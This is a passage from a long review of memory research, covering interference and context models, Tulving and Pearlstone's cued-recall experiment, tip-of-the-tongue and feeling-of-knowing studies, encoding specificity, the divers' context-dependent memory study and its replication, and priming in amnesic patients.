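Changes in context explain why the older answer recovers. Suppose that "chair" has equally strong links to both images and that nothing else in memory interferes. Right after the second list, the context link might be 0.8 for the newer answer, "tree", and 0.2 for the older one, "dog", so the person samples "dog" on 20 per cent of attempts. Later the links have fallen to 0.3 and 0.15, and the person samples "dog" on 33 per cent of attempts, because the link to "tree" has weakened by a larger proportion. The older answer therefore interferes more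 with the newer one as time passes, which is why proactive interference grows with delay.

One set of parameter values reproduced the general pattern of many experiments:

- On Briggs's test, which took whichever answer came to mind first, first-list answers became more frequent after a delay.
- In a 1968 experiment by Postman, Stark and Fraser, people learned three lists with the same cues. Between 2 and 20 minutes later, recall of the first list rose, recall of the second hardly changed and recall of the third fell.
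- Interference is slight when people choose the answer from several alternatives. The model gives 6.47 correct out of seven with a competing list and 6.80 without one.
- In a 1981 experiment by John Anderson, people answered more slowly when there was interference, even after extra practice had made them equally accurate.

The third of these results bears on Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because in the model competition alone slightly reduces accuracy when people choose between answers. Martin's finding that people recall the two answers independently is also weaker evidence against competition than it seemed. In the simulations, the correlation between recalling one answer and recalling the other stayed between −0.14 and 0.05, because "tree" competes with "dog" whether or not the person recalls "tree".

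Bjork reports in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* that access shifts from newer memories to older ones as time passes, and that this happens beyond word lists, over many time scales and in several species. In Mensink and Raaijmakers's model, however, the absolute level of first-list recall rises only under some conditions. Recall can dip before it rises, so an experimenter who tests at the wrong two delays would miss the recovery. If the parameter Z is ten times larger, ordinary forgetting completely outweighs the recovery. This may explain why experimenters disagreed about whether recovery occurs, but it also makes the prediction hard to refute. Mensink and Raaijmakers found no published evidence of the initial dip.

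Most of their fits were only qualitative. When they fitted Anderson's data numerically, their error was about twice that of Anderson's own model, though much of his advantage came from one additional assumption about speed. They were confident that his later theory, ACT*, could explain most of the same interference results. Neither theory includes unlearning. Both can explain a fall in recall over time, ACT* through the decay of memory traces and theirs through changes in context that leave the traces intact.

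## Availability and accessibility, 1966

Mensink and Raaijmakers showed that a model can reproduce forgetting while every trace stays intact, but only an experiment can show whether people's traces stay intact. The best-known such experiment predates their model. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) asked why people forget words within minutes of hearing them.

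Someone who hears a long list of familiar words can repeat each one as it comes, but a few minutes later can write down only some of them. Two explanations current in 1966 implied that the missing words were no longer in memory, either because their traces had decayed or because later words had displaced them. A third, from a model by Edward Feigenbaum, was that learned material survives but becomes hard to find as the network of associations grows.

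Experimenters had already compared free recall with recognition, but Tulving and Pearlstone thought this comparison inconclusive, because a person's memory trace might be good enough for recognizing a word but too poor for producing it. They wanted to compare two groups that both had to produce the words, one of them with help.

### The experiment

Tulving and Pearlstone tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area during ordinary class periods, and kept the records of 929. Each class heard one tape-recorded list once. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, in categories of one, two or four words, which made nine combinations. Each category name was read out before its words. One 12-word list began with "four-footed animals", "cow", "rat", then "weapons", "bomb", "cannon". The students were told that they had to remember the words but not the category names.

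Half the students in each class then received answer booklets containing only numbered lines. The other half received booklets listing all the category names in their original order, with the right number of lines after each. The students had one, two or four minutes, depending on the length of the list. None of them knew beforehand that there would be two kinds of test.

This secrecy was essential to the argument because students who expected to see the category names might have listened differently and stored different words, and better recall would then not be evidence about retrieval. The two groups had the same experience until the test began, so on average they should have had the same words in memory at that moment, and any difference in recall must have come from the test.

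The groups were not perfectly matched. Everyone first recalled a practice list of 24 adjectives without cues, and the 18 groups' averages ranged from 8.81 to 10.06 words. That spread was wider than would be expected by chance, and Tulving and Pearlstone could not explain it. However, students' practice scores only weakly predicted their later scores, so the mismatch probably mattered little.

### Recall with and without category names

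Students who saw the category names recalled more words on all nine lists. The advantage was smallest, and not statistically significant, for 12 words in categories of four. It was largest for 48 words, each in its own category, where the names added 19.8 words, or 126 per cent (roughly 35 words with the names and 16 without). The students who did not see the names must therefore have had about 20 more words in memory than they wrote down.

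An obvious objection is that a student who sees "weapons" can write "bomb" without remembering it. Students with cues did write more wrong words that fitted a category, on every list but one. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect for 24 words in categories of four, the list with the smallest significant difference:

| 24 words in categories of four | Words written | Correct | Wrong but in a listed category |
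|---|---|---|---|
| With category names | 17.7 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| Without category names | 14.6 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

The cued students wrote 3.1 more words than the others. When people in an earlier study named members of these categories, they produced the average word on the list with a probability of 0.052. If all 3.1 extra words were guesses, the cued students should have gotten only about 0.16 more words right (3.1 × 0.052). They actually got 1.7 more right, over ten times as many as guessing would predict.

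This estimate may be too low, because a guess can match any of the four words in its category. Multiplying by four gives about 0.64, still well below 1.7. Guessing matters even less for the 48 single-word categories. The average probability over all the lists was 0.065, so a student who guessed in every category would get about three words right.

A student given the category name "weapons" might also silently run through the weapons he knows until one seems familiar. He would then be partly recognizing "bomb" rather than recalling it. Some trace of the word must remain for it to seem familiar, so the category name has still helped him retrieve something from memory. But that trace may be poorer than Tulving and Pearlstone concluded, because they thought students had stored enough to reproduce the word.

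All the students then took a second test with the category names provided. Those who had seen the names before recalled almost the same number of words, an average of 21.20 compared with 21.17 on the first test. Those who had not seen them improved on every list except the one with 12 words in categories of four. They had not heard the list again, so they must have had the additional words in memory during the first test.

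The students first tested without the names never caught up with those who had seen the names from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone declined to analyse this shortfall, because the first test might have changed what was in memory. Some words could have decayed while students tried to recall without help, or the words they recalled could have interfered with the rest.

### Reaching a category and reaching its words

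Tulving and Pearlstone also divided each student's score into two parts. They counted a category as recalled if the student produced at least one word from it. Then

words recalled = categories recalled × words recalled per recalled category

A student who recalls 20 words from 8 categories averages 2.5 words per recalled category. Across the six lists with more than one word per category, students averaged 2.32 words per recalled category both with and without the category names. The names therefore improved recall only by helping students remember words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely.

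This explains why the benefit varied so much. Twelve words in categories of four make only three categories, and few students would overlook one of them, but a list with 48 categories gives them far more to overlook. Doubling the list from 24 to 48 words hardly changed recall within categories, which went from 2.21 words to 2.18.

Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that recall depends on two independent processes, one for reaching a group of words and another for reaching the words inside it. Students without cues seemed to search the same way, since they almost always wrote the words from a category one after another. The second process can fail even when the first has succeeded. On the 48-word list with four words per category, students who were given the category names recalled, on average, only about 2.6 words from each category in which they recalled any.

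### Repeated tests without further study

A person can also recover words without any new cue, as in Tulving's 1967 experiment, where the words people recalled varied across three successive tests. Karpicke and Roediger (2007) report in *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* that the list had 36 words and that each study period and test lasted 36 seconds. One group repeated a cycle of one study period and three tests six times. They did not see the list again within a cycle, so if someone recalled a word on the first test, missed it on the second and recalled it on the third, it was available all along.

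Subjects had only 36 seconds to report up to 36 words aloud, so they may have thought of some words but run out of time. Karpicke and Roediger gave their subjects two minutes per test to avoid this.

The tests also taught people the list. One of Tulving's two other groups alternated study and tests, and the other studied three times for every test. By the end the three groups had studied the list 6, 12 or 18 times, but they had learned it about equally well. Taking a test evidently strengthens memory, so successive tests do not measure an unchanging store. This practice does not easily explain the recovered words, however, because a person who misses a word on the first test has not practised recalling it.

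*Spontaneous remembering after recall failure*, published in *Science* in 1974, reported a clearer case. People learned lists of 20 items, and the experimenter stopped presenting each word once they had recalled it. Their recall still kept rising, and most of the words they later missed came back without another presentation. They had certainly taken these words in, because they had already recalled each one once.

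### Words on the tip of the tongue

People often insist that they know a word they cannot produce. Harvard psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill tested such claims in 1966. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, they report reading 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "sextant". Students who felt sure they knew a word and were about to recall it guessed its first letter and number of syllables and wrote down any similar words that came to mind. The experimenter then read out the answer.

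The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them, they either accepted the answer as the word they had been seeking or found their own word without help. They had guessed the first letter correctly in 57 per cent of these cases. Students searching for "sampan" thought of "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong", which sound like it, and of "barge" and "houseboat", which are similar in meaning. Words similar in meaning had the same first letter as the missing word only 8 per cent of the time.

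A student who hears "sampan" might simply agree that this was the word, so Brown and McNeill drew attention to 36 cases in which students recalled the right word before anyone read it out. The students had guessed the first letter correctly in 20 of these cases.

Brown and McNeill considered two explanations. The first was a gap in storage. Memory might contain only a fragment of "sextant", such as its first and last letters and its number of syllables. The student would then recognize the word when the experimenter said it, but would equally accept an invented word such as "sektant". The second was a failure of access, in which memory contains the whole word but the middle letters are too faint to read at first. The experiment did not test students with invented words, but a fragment alone cannot explain how some of them went on to recall the whole word unaided. Alan Brown (1991), in *A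 Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, estimates that people have a word on the tip of their tongue about once a week, and find it during the experience about half the time.

The first-letter results are less impressive than they once seemed. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, point out that Brown and McNeill did not ask for first letters when students failed to recall a word but did not feel it was on the tip of the tongue. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, added that comparison and, according to Cleary and Schwartz, found more correct partial information when the word was on the tip of the tongue.

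In 2023 Huebert and colleagues explained the difference another way. Suppose someone offers first letters for eight of ten words on the tip of the tongue and gets four right, but offers letters for only four of ten other missing words and gets two right. Accuracy is 40 per cent for the first set and 20 per cent for the second if all ten words are counted, but 50 per cent for both if only the letters offered are counted. When Huebert and colleagues counted only the letters offered, the advantage disappeared. People were more willing to offer letters for words on the tip of their tongue, but those letters were no more accurate. Still, Cleary and Schwartz report that the tip-of-the-tongue feeling strongly predicts whether people will pick the right word from several alternatives.

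### The feeling of knowing

People can also judge whether they know an answer even when they do not feel close to recalling it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested these judgements in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to answer questions, predicted which of the missed answers they would recognize, and then took a multiple-choice test. Hart found the predictions relatively accurate.

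Dozens of later experiments used versions of this method. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) summarizes the usual result as reliably better than chance but far from perfect. In the paper's first experiment, 32 students ranked questions they had failed to answer by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answers. The correlation between these rankings and actual recognition, measured by gamma, was 0.29. This means that when a student later recognized the answer to one of two questions but not the other, the student had ranked the recognized one higher about 65 per cent of the time, leaving out ties.

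Multiple-choice tests are noisy because people can guess or rule out wrong answers, so Nelson and colleagues also flashed the correct answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and lengthened the flash until the student could identify it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes to identify answers they felt they knew. In a second experiment, the feeling of knowing also predicted how well people relearned the answers. Ebbinghaus had used relearning to find differences among things he could not recall, and people apparently have some sense of those differences.

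Koriat (1993) argues in *How Do We Know That We Know?* that people infer what they know from whatever comes to mind as they search their memory. Someone trying to name the small principality between France and Spain might think readily of Liechtenstein, and feel as sure of knowing the answer as someone who is about to think of Andorra. Hart had proposed an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in storage. Koriat compares this to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them, and argues that people have no such directory.

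If Koriat is right, a strong feeling of knowing is only indirect evidence that an item is available, because wrong information can also produce it. A weak feeling is poor evidence that the item is absent, because it may arise when nothing comes to mind, which can also happen when an item is available but inaccessible.

### When cues fail

Category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students recall words from a list, but giving people some of the list's own words can impair their recall of the rest, as it did in Slamecka's 1968 experiment. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. Kimball, Bjork and colleagues (2008) describe the same impairment with lists of close associates of one missing word, such as "anger".

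Slamecka inferred that people store the words of a list independently, since otherwise one word should help them find another. *Reexamination of trace storage in free recall* (1975) challenged this inference. Participants sorted 84 unrelated words into 28 groups of three, choosing the groups themselves, and then tried to recall the words with no cues, with pairs from the same group as cues, or with random pairs as cues. The results supported the view that people store such groups as units and that suitable cues can give access to them.

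A cue may therefore help only if it leads to a group that the person would otherwise have missed. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names led students to more categories but did not help them recall more words within the categories they had already reached. A cue word from a group the person would have found anyway helps little, and may reduce recall by competing with the missing words or disrupting the order in which the person would have searched for them. This reduction can disappear when each missing word has a separate cue, which suggests that the words are still in memory.

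If Tulving and Pearlstone had used only words from the list as cues, they might have found no benefit and wrongly concluded that the unrecalled words were no longer in memory. Recalling a word with a cue shows that it was available, provided guessing cannot explain the recall, but failing to recall it does not show that it was absent, because another cue might have worked.

People sometimes fail to recognize a word that they can recall from a cue, as in the experiment with word pairs in *When is recall higher than recognition?* So even when someone is shown the word itself, failing to recognize it does not prove that it is gone from memory. Which cues work depends partly on how the person first took in the word, and Tulving studied this over the next few years.

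Recall tests can establish only a minimum for how many words are available in memory. For the list of 48 words, each from a different category, that minimum rose from about 16 words to about 35, less a few lucky guesses, when students saw the category names. Better cues might have raised it further. If many cues that work for similar words fail for one word, that word is more likely to be gone from memory, but this is never certain. Students still failed to recall about 13 words when they saw the category names, and Tulving and Pearlstone accepted that some of these might have decayed or been erased by later words.

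## Cues, context and encoding specificity, from 1968

Tulving and Pearlstone's students heard each category name just before its words, so they could connect "weapons" with "bomb" while they listened. The names may have worked as cues because the students made that connection during the list, or because English speakers already associate bombs with weapons. If existing associations are enough, a tester can choose cues from general knowledge, and a word that does not come back after several good cues is probably gone from memory. If people have to make the connection while they study, a tester who does not know how someone thought about a word while studying it may be using the wrong cues.

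In 1968 Tulving and Shirley Osler gave people lists of 24 words to learn, and some lists had a weakly related cue word beside each item. The cues improved recall at the test only if people had also seen them during study. Tulving and Osler inferred that a cue works only if the person stores its relation to the word at the same time as the word itself. This principle became known as encoding specificity.

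An anonymous reviewer of their paper had what the journal's editor called "vehement objections". He could not believe that experimenters were unable to control people's recall by using their long history with words. *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970) reported three more experiments in answer to him. Thomson and Tulving called the opposing view associative continuity, on which "white" should help people recall "black" however they studied it, because the two words already go together.

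### Weak cues and strong cues

For each word to be learned, Thomson and Tulving chose a weak cue and a strong cue that were unrelated to each other. For BLACK the weak cue was "train" and the strong cue "white". When people say the first word that comes to mind, an average of 42 per cent give the target after the strong cue and 1 per cent after the weak one. In the first experiment, 180 students at the University of Toronto saw 24 words once, for three seconds each, either alone or with one kind of cue. Separate groups then took different tests. The table gives the average number of words they recalled.

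| Cue during study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues helped only the students who had studied with them, as Tulving and Osler had found. The most important group studied BLACK with "train" and then saw "white" at the test. A strict reading of encoding specificity predicts that they should recall no more than the 10.7 words recalled by the group without cues, while associative continuity predicts about 19. They recalled 13.9, which matched neither prediction.

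Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied the words in their own way. In the second experiment, they gave students two lists with the same weak cues at study and test so that they would learn to rely on them. These students recalled 18.3 words out of 24. On a later list, the experimenters switched to strong cues without warning, and recall dropped to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 recalled by another group without cues. The same strong cues raised recall from 11 words to more than 16 among students who had studied the words alone.

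A score of 5.5 is surprisingly low. If the students had written the first word each strong cue brought to mind, they should have got about ten right by association alone (0.42 × 24). Either the sudden change confused them, or many thought of "black" but did not believe it had been on the list.

Thomson and Tulving designed the third experiment to reduce the confusion. Each of 24 students learned lists that mixed weak and strong cues, and the final test sheet marked every cue as "old" or "new". The students recalled 73 per cent of the words when they saw the weak cues they had studied, but 33 per cent when they saw new strong cues. Thomson and Tulving treated 33 per cent as equivalent to recall without cues, but the comparison is loose because this experiment had no uncued test.

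The opposite switch, from strong cues at study to weak ones at the test, reduced recall to 3 per cent. In both switches students were tested with cues they had not studied, so encoding specificity does not explain why one was so much worse than the other. Thomson and Tulving admitted that the difference fitted associative continuity better. They also had trouble explaining Harry Bahrick's experiments, in which cues that appeared only at the test helped recall a good deal. Some of his weak and strong cues were close in meaning, such as "child" and "boy", and he had told people to guess if necessary. Either might explain the discrepancy, but Thomson and Tulving could not show that it did.

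### Words people recalled but did not recognize

Students may have thought of "black" and rejected it, which would fit a different theory of how cues work. In the generate-and-recognize account, a cue first makes people think of words that go with it. They then check each word and report the ones they recognize from the list. Strong cues help because they bring the right word to mind.

On this account, a word has to pass the recognition check before anyone reports it, so people should never recall a word that they would fail to recognize. Tulving had already found exceptions in *When is recall higher than recognition?*. Sixteen students learned 48 pairs such as tooth–ache and air–port until they could supply the second word of every pair twice in a row. They then looked for those second words in a printed list of 96, with no time limit, and missed an average of 4.6. They wrongly accepted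 an average of fewer than one new word each, so they were not ticking words at random.

Tulving and Thomson produced a far larger failure in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure, which had four phases:

1. Participants studied weakly related pairs such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals and knew that the other word might help them later. "Whisky" encouraged them to think of water as something to drink.
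2. They saw a new word, "lake", which has a strong association with water of a different kind, and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Someone might write "water", "swim", "cup", "blue", "fish" and "boat".
3. They read through what they had written and circled any words they remembered studying. Many left "water" uncircled.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that had gone with it.

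Participants recognized 24 per cent of the studied words that they had generated, but recalled 63 per cent of the studied words when given the original cues. In the third phase, they missed most of the studied words even while looking at them in their own handwriting. Tulving and Thomson proposed that people had stored a particular idea of water. The cue "whisky" led them back to that idea, but the word "water", which they had written down as something found in a lake, did not.

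The first percentage is a share of only the words that participants generated, whereas the second is a share of all the target words. This difference could make the gap look larger than it was, but it cannot explain the whole gap. According to Hannon and Craik, participants produced 70 per cent of the target words as their first response. For every 100 target words, then, they generated 70 and recalled 63. Even if they recalled all 30 words that they had not generated, they must also have recalled at least 33 of the 70 that they had. That is 47 per cent of the generated words, about twice the proportion they recognized.

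Caution is harder to rule out. A participant who circles only the words he is sure of will recognize few, but in the last phase he knows that every cue has an answer and may be more willing to guess. Leo Postman, the interference theorist, reported in 1975 that recall was no better than recognition in his version of the experiment, whether people generated the words themselves or read them on a prepared test. He also found that strong cues worked much better than weak ones, whichever kind people had studied with, and concluded that the phenomenon was not very general. However, his participants recalled more when the cues stayed the same than when they changed, and Tulving's students had also failed to recognize words on a prepared list.

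Defenders of generate-and-recognize theory could also say that "lake" makes people generate "water" in a different sense from the one they studied. If memory has separate entries for the water in a glass and the water in a lake, a participant who rejects the second has made no mistake. If so, recognition should not fail for words with only one meaning. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, tested this by asking 24 people first to recognize the surnames of famous people and then to recall them from cues. They often failed to recognize common names such as Cooper that they could recall. For names that belong to one well-known person, such as Kierkegaard, this happened only 1.4 per cent of the time. His result supports the idea of a recognition check, but if that check depends on which water a person had in mind during study, defenders of the theory have accepted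 much of what Tulving was claiming.

Recognition failure also does not seem to come only from the odd third phase of Tulving and Thomson's procedure. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory! Why can I recall a thing but not recognize it?* summarizes experiments from 2021 that linked recognition failure to the presence of cues during recall. The experiments also suggested that it probably occurs even when nobody asks people to decide whether they recognize a word. Electrical recordings from the scalp differed between recalled words that people recognized and those they did not.

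### Divers on land and underwater

McGeoch and Estes had both assumed that surroundings, as well as words, can act as cues. If encoding specificity applies to places, people should remember material best in the place where they learned it.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley published in 1975. Divers heard lists of words either on land or underwater, and four minutes later wrote down what they could remember in one place or the other. Every diver went through all four combinations, in open water near Oban in Scotland. Vaia's *Cue Dependent Forgetting* gives the average number of words they recalled:

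| | Learned on land | Learned underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled on land | 13.5 | 8.4 |
| Recalled underwater | 8.6 | 11.4 |

Divers recalled an average of 12.5 words when they learned and recalled them in the same place, and 8.5, nearly a third fewer, when the places differed. The disruption of moving does not seem to explain this drop alone, because in a second experiment divers who left the land, entered the water and came back did about as well as those who had stayed put.

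Textbooks repeated the result for decades before anyone published a direct replication. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory on land and underwater*, tested 16 divers, about as many as in the original. They recalled no more words when tested where they had learned them than when tested in the other environment. They even recalled words learned underwater better on land. Murre's *Addendum* (2022) corrected a statistical flaw in his analysis, and the correction made the failure to replicate clearer.

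The two experiments differed in ways that might matter. Murre's divers sat in a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, while Godden and Baddeley's went down about 7 metres in cold water. The original experiment took four days, but Murre's divers completed all four conditions in an hour and a half, in front of a television crew, so words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. His divers also recalled fewer words overall and learned less well underwater, perhaps because of the loudspeakers, although an instructor in the pool said the words were clearly audible.

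The size of the original effect is a separate reason to doubt it. Psychologists often express such effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and usually call 0.8 large. Murre estimates that d was about 2.7 in the original experiment. For context effects on free recall in general, he gives about 0.25, citing a 2001 meta-analysis by Steven Smith and Edward Vela. At 0.25, a typical person tested where they learned the material would do better than about 60 per cent of people tested somewhere else. An experiment with sixteen divers should easily detect an effect as large as the original, but would usually miss one of ordinary size. Murre's result is therefore strong evidence against the original figure but very weak evidence against a small effect.

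Virtual reality is a cheaper way to change someone's surroundings, but the results so far are mixed. In *Context dependent memory effects* (2021), people studied items in a virtual ocean or on a virtual Mars and recalled them better in the world where they had studied them. The benefit was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world, so a place may help more when people connect it with what they are learning. In *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley* (2026), Bibik, Arnett and colleagues tried to reproduce the diving result with virtual environments and failed. Their study is a conference poster, and its abstract doesn't give the number of participants, so it adds little support to Murre's finding.

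Surroundings matter less when people have a better cue. Godden and Baddeley repeated the experiment in 1980 with a recognition test, and Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* reports that testing divers where they had learned the words made no difference. A diver recalling a list has little besides the water to remind him of it, but in a recognition test he sees the words themselves. According to Murre, later experimenters found that surroundings did affect recognition under some conditions.

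The matching condition can also be a bodily state, an effect psychologists call state-dependent recall. Someone who learned something while drunk may remember it better when drunk again than when sober, though drinking generally makes recall worse. This effect is also strongest in free recall. Place and bodily state are not always easy to separate. Murre points out that pressure at depth might change a diver's physiology, in which case Godden and Baddeley's result would be partly an effect of bodily state.

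### A cue has to single out its target

Small context effects are a problem for the view that recall depends on how closely the test resembles the study session. Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that remembering is a matter of telling one memory from others, and that a closer match does not itself cause better recall. The two usually go together, he argues, because a closely matching cue is likely to include something unique to the target.

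Suppose a woman parks in the same garage on five mornings and later tries to remember where she left the car on Tuesday. All five memories include the garage and the morning, but only Tuesday's includes a red van in the next bay. Assume her chance of retrieving Tuesday's memory is the number of features it shares with the cue, divided by the sum of that number for all five memories.

| Cue | Features shared with Tuesday | Features shared with each other day | Chance of retrieving Tuesday |
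|---|---|---|---|
| Red van | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 100% |
| Red van, garage | 2 | 1 | 2/(2 + 4) = 33% |
| Red van, garage, morning | 3 | 2 | 3/(3 + 8) = 27% |

Each added feature makes the cue more like Tuesday's memory but makes recall worse, because the feature also brings the other four days to mind.

The exact figures depend on the rule for combining cues. Mensink and Raaijmakers multiply their strengths, so a feature that all the memories share equally would cancel out, and recall would stay the same as the match improved. Thinking about the garage doesn't help her under either rule.

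An online textbook hosted by the University of Prince Edward Island makes the same point with a list of 99 words and one picture. The cue "picture" leaves people only one item to consider, while "word" leaves them 99, even though both cues describe their items equally accurately. In *Memory as Discrimination*, Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012) tested the two views against each other in four experiments, and they present their findings as a challenge to the idea that match is what matters.

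A match between study and test can still have a marked effect on performance. In *Investigating the encoding-retrieval match in recognition memory*, Dewhurst and Knott (2010) found that people recognized words more accurately when they solved anagrams of them at both study and test, even if the two anagrams of a word were different. The advantage disappeared when the test used another kind of puzzle, such as completing a word with missing letters. Nairne disputes only that a match is enough by itself. He expects a closer match to help whenever it makes people more likely to use distinctive features.

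His argument also changes how to read Thomson and Tulving's results. When students saw "train" beside BLACK, they had a cue that matched their memory of the word and also pointed to no other word on the list. The experiments did not separate these two advantages.

### Whether the principle is circular

Critics also make a more basic complaint about encoding specificity, that no result could count against it when the only evidence of what someone encoded is whether the cue worked. Its defenders can say that the person must have encoded the cue with the word if the cue works, and must not have if it fails. Tulving's later wording is open to the same charge. As Hannon and Craik quote him, recollection occurs if and only if the trace and the information at retrieval are "sufficiently similar". He did not say how much similarity is sufficient, so defenders could attribute any success to enough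 similarity and any failure to too little.

Thomson and Tulving came close to arguing this way in 1970. When strong cues helped more than the principle predicted, they suggested that some students had not encoded the words with the weak cues. Had they stopped there, they would have saved the principle by redescribing a result that contradicted it. But they could test their suggestion. If strong cues had helped because students paid too little attention to the weak ones, students who had learned to rely on weak cues should gain nothing from strong ones. Their second experiment could have contradicted this prediction, but it supported it.

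A more direct remedy is to measure the overlap between study and test independently of memory performance. Hannon and Craik set out to do this because Tulving and Thomson's average recognition rate of 24 per cent hid large differences between words. Participants recognized some words, such as "queen" and "stupid", more than half the time. They never recognized others, such as "cold" and "water", although between 13 and 21 people had generated each of them. Hannon and Craik suspected that the words people never recognized were those whose meaning had changed most between study and test.

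In their first experiment, 60 students studied pairs in which the cue was similar in meaning to the target (milkmaid–WOMAN), contrasted with it (groom–WOMAN) or was unrelated to it (floor–WOMAN). The students then generated words from a new cue that was either similar ("female") or contrasting ("man"). Twenty other people rated how alike the target's sense was in the two phases. The ratings were highest when both cues were similar or both were contrasting, so recognition should have been best in those two cases. The table gives the percentage of generated targets that students recognized.

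| Cue during study | Generated from a similar cue | Generated from a contrasting cue |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 46 | 46 |
| Contrasting | 32 | 53 |
| Unrelated | 27 | 36 |

Recognition was good in both matching conditions and, as predicted, poorer for words studied with a contrasting cue and generated from a similar one. It should also have been poor in the opposite mismatch, but it was 46 per cent, level with one of the matching conditions. Hannon and Craik suggested that a similar cue makes people think about a word more fully when they study it, which helps them recognize it later whatever the test. That may be right, but they added this second factor after seeing the first set of results.

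Encoding specificity is therefore testable when the experimenter controls or measures what people encode, and it passes some tests and fails others. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what was encoded. If a man cannot recall a name after several reminders, one can always say that he encoded it in some other way and needs a different cue, which may be true, but the principle gives no reason to think so.

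## Memory without recollection in amnesia and priming, from 1968

Tulving's tests all asked people to think back to a list, and when someone could not, the experimenter could only try another cue. An experimenter can also look for a trace by setting a task that does not mention the past, such as filling in the missing letters of a word, and seeing whether people do better with words they met earlier. Relearning can work this way too, if nobody tells the learner that the list is an old one.

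Psychologists speak of priming when an earlier encounter with an item makes a person process it faster or produce it more often. In 1985 Graf and Schacter distinguished explicit memory, the conscious recollection of an experience, from implicit memory, which affects performance without recollection. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, warn that a test's instructions cannot guarantee which form a person uses. Someone asked to complete partial words may notice that the answers came from an earlier list and start trying to remember it. They therefore call tests direct or indirect, depending on whether the instructions mention the earlier experience.

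Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia, who have great difficulty learning anything new but whose other mental abilities are much less affected. One common cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of brain damage that often follows severe alcoholism and a lack of thiamine. According to *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, patients often remember very little after more than 30 seconds of distraction.

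### Fragments of words and pictures

The British neuropsychologists Warrington and Weiskrantz introduced a test that used drawings and words with parts missing in *New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients* (1968). Amnesic patients first saw a very incomplete version of each item, then fuller ones until they could name it. When they went through the series again later, they could name items from less complete versions than before. But they did badly when asked to recall or recognize what they had seen.

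Warrington and Weiskrantz asked in *Amnesic syndrome* (1970) whether amnesia resulted from a failure of consolidation, the process that makes a new memory trace last, or of retrieval. In their later experiments, amnesic patients studied words such as MOTEL and BRIDE. When shown the first three letters, MOT and BRI, as cues, they produced the studied words as often as people with normal memory did.

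As with Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, success with a cue suggested that the words were stored but hard to retrieve. Fragments might have helped because few words fit them. If competition between responses was unusually strong in these patients, a cue that ruled out most of the competitors would be especially helpful.

### The same stems under two instructions

The retrieval account weakened when experimenters examined the instructions they had given patients. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork describe a 1984 experiment by Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler in which patients and people with normal memory studied words and then saw three-letter stems such as REA, each of which typically fit about ten English words.

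When people were asked to complete each stem with the first word that came to mind, having studied a word made both groups more likely to produce it, and by the same amount. This advantage faded at the same rate in both groups and was gone by about two hours after study. When people were asked to use the stems to recall words from the list, the patients did far worse than the others.

Amnesic patients who had studied REASON were as likely as anyone else to write it when asked simply to complete REA, but they could not use REA to remember it. If stems corrected a failure of retrieval, they should have helped under both instructions. Patients in the earlier experiments may have done well because they treated the task as a guessing game. Graf, Squire and Mandler's result does not rule out the view that patients stored the whole experience and that amnesia damages only deliberate retrieval, but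 it means that a completed stem is no longer evidence for that view.

The retrieval account had other problems. Amnesic patients tend to remember the distant past better than the period just before their illness, whereas a general failure of retrieval should affect old memories too. People with normal memory also showed a similar difference in performance between tests when experimenters waited a week before testing them. By the time of *Amnesia* (1982), Warrington and Weiskrantz had proposed that patients can still learn through repetition, or by forming simple links between a stimulus and a response, when the task needs no further thought.

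Other indirect tests gave similar results. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork review a large number of them, including these:

- After studying the pair table–chair, people were more than twice as likely to answer "chair" when they gave the first word that "table" brought to mind. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome showed as much priming as controls, but did worse when they tried to recall the second word of each pair.
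- Patients practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 31 moves, four times a day for four days. They improved as much as controls, but were close to chance at recognizing positions they had passed through. A patient known as H. M., who became amnesic after brain surgery, still showed large savings a year later.
- Electroconvulsive therapy causes temporary amnesia. When psychiatric patients learned words 45 minutes after a treatment, their priming was normal and their recognition was at chance. Recognition took about nine hours to return to nearly normal.

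Another group of experimenters could not reproduce normal learning of the Tower of Hanoi in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, and blamed the patients' difficulty in planning. But the pattern does not depend on any one experiment, because it appears in many tasks and kinds of patient.

### A week later and seventeen years later

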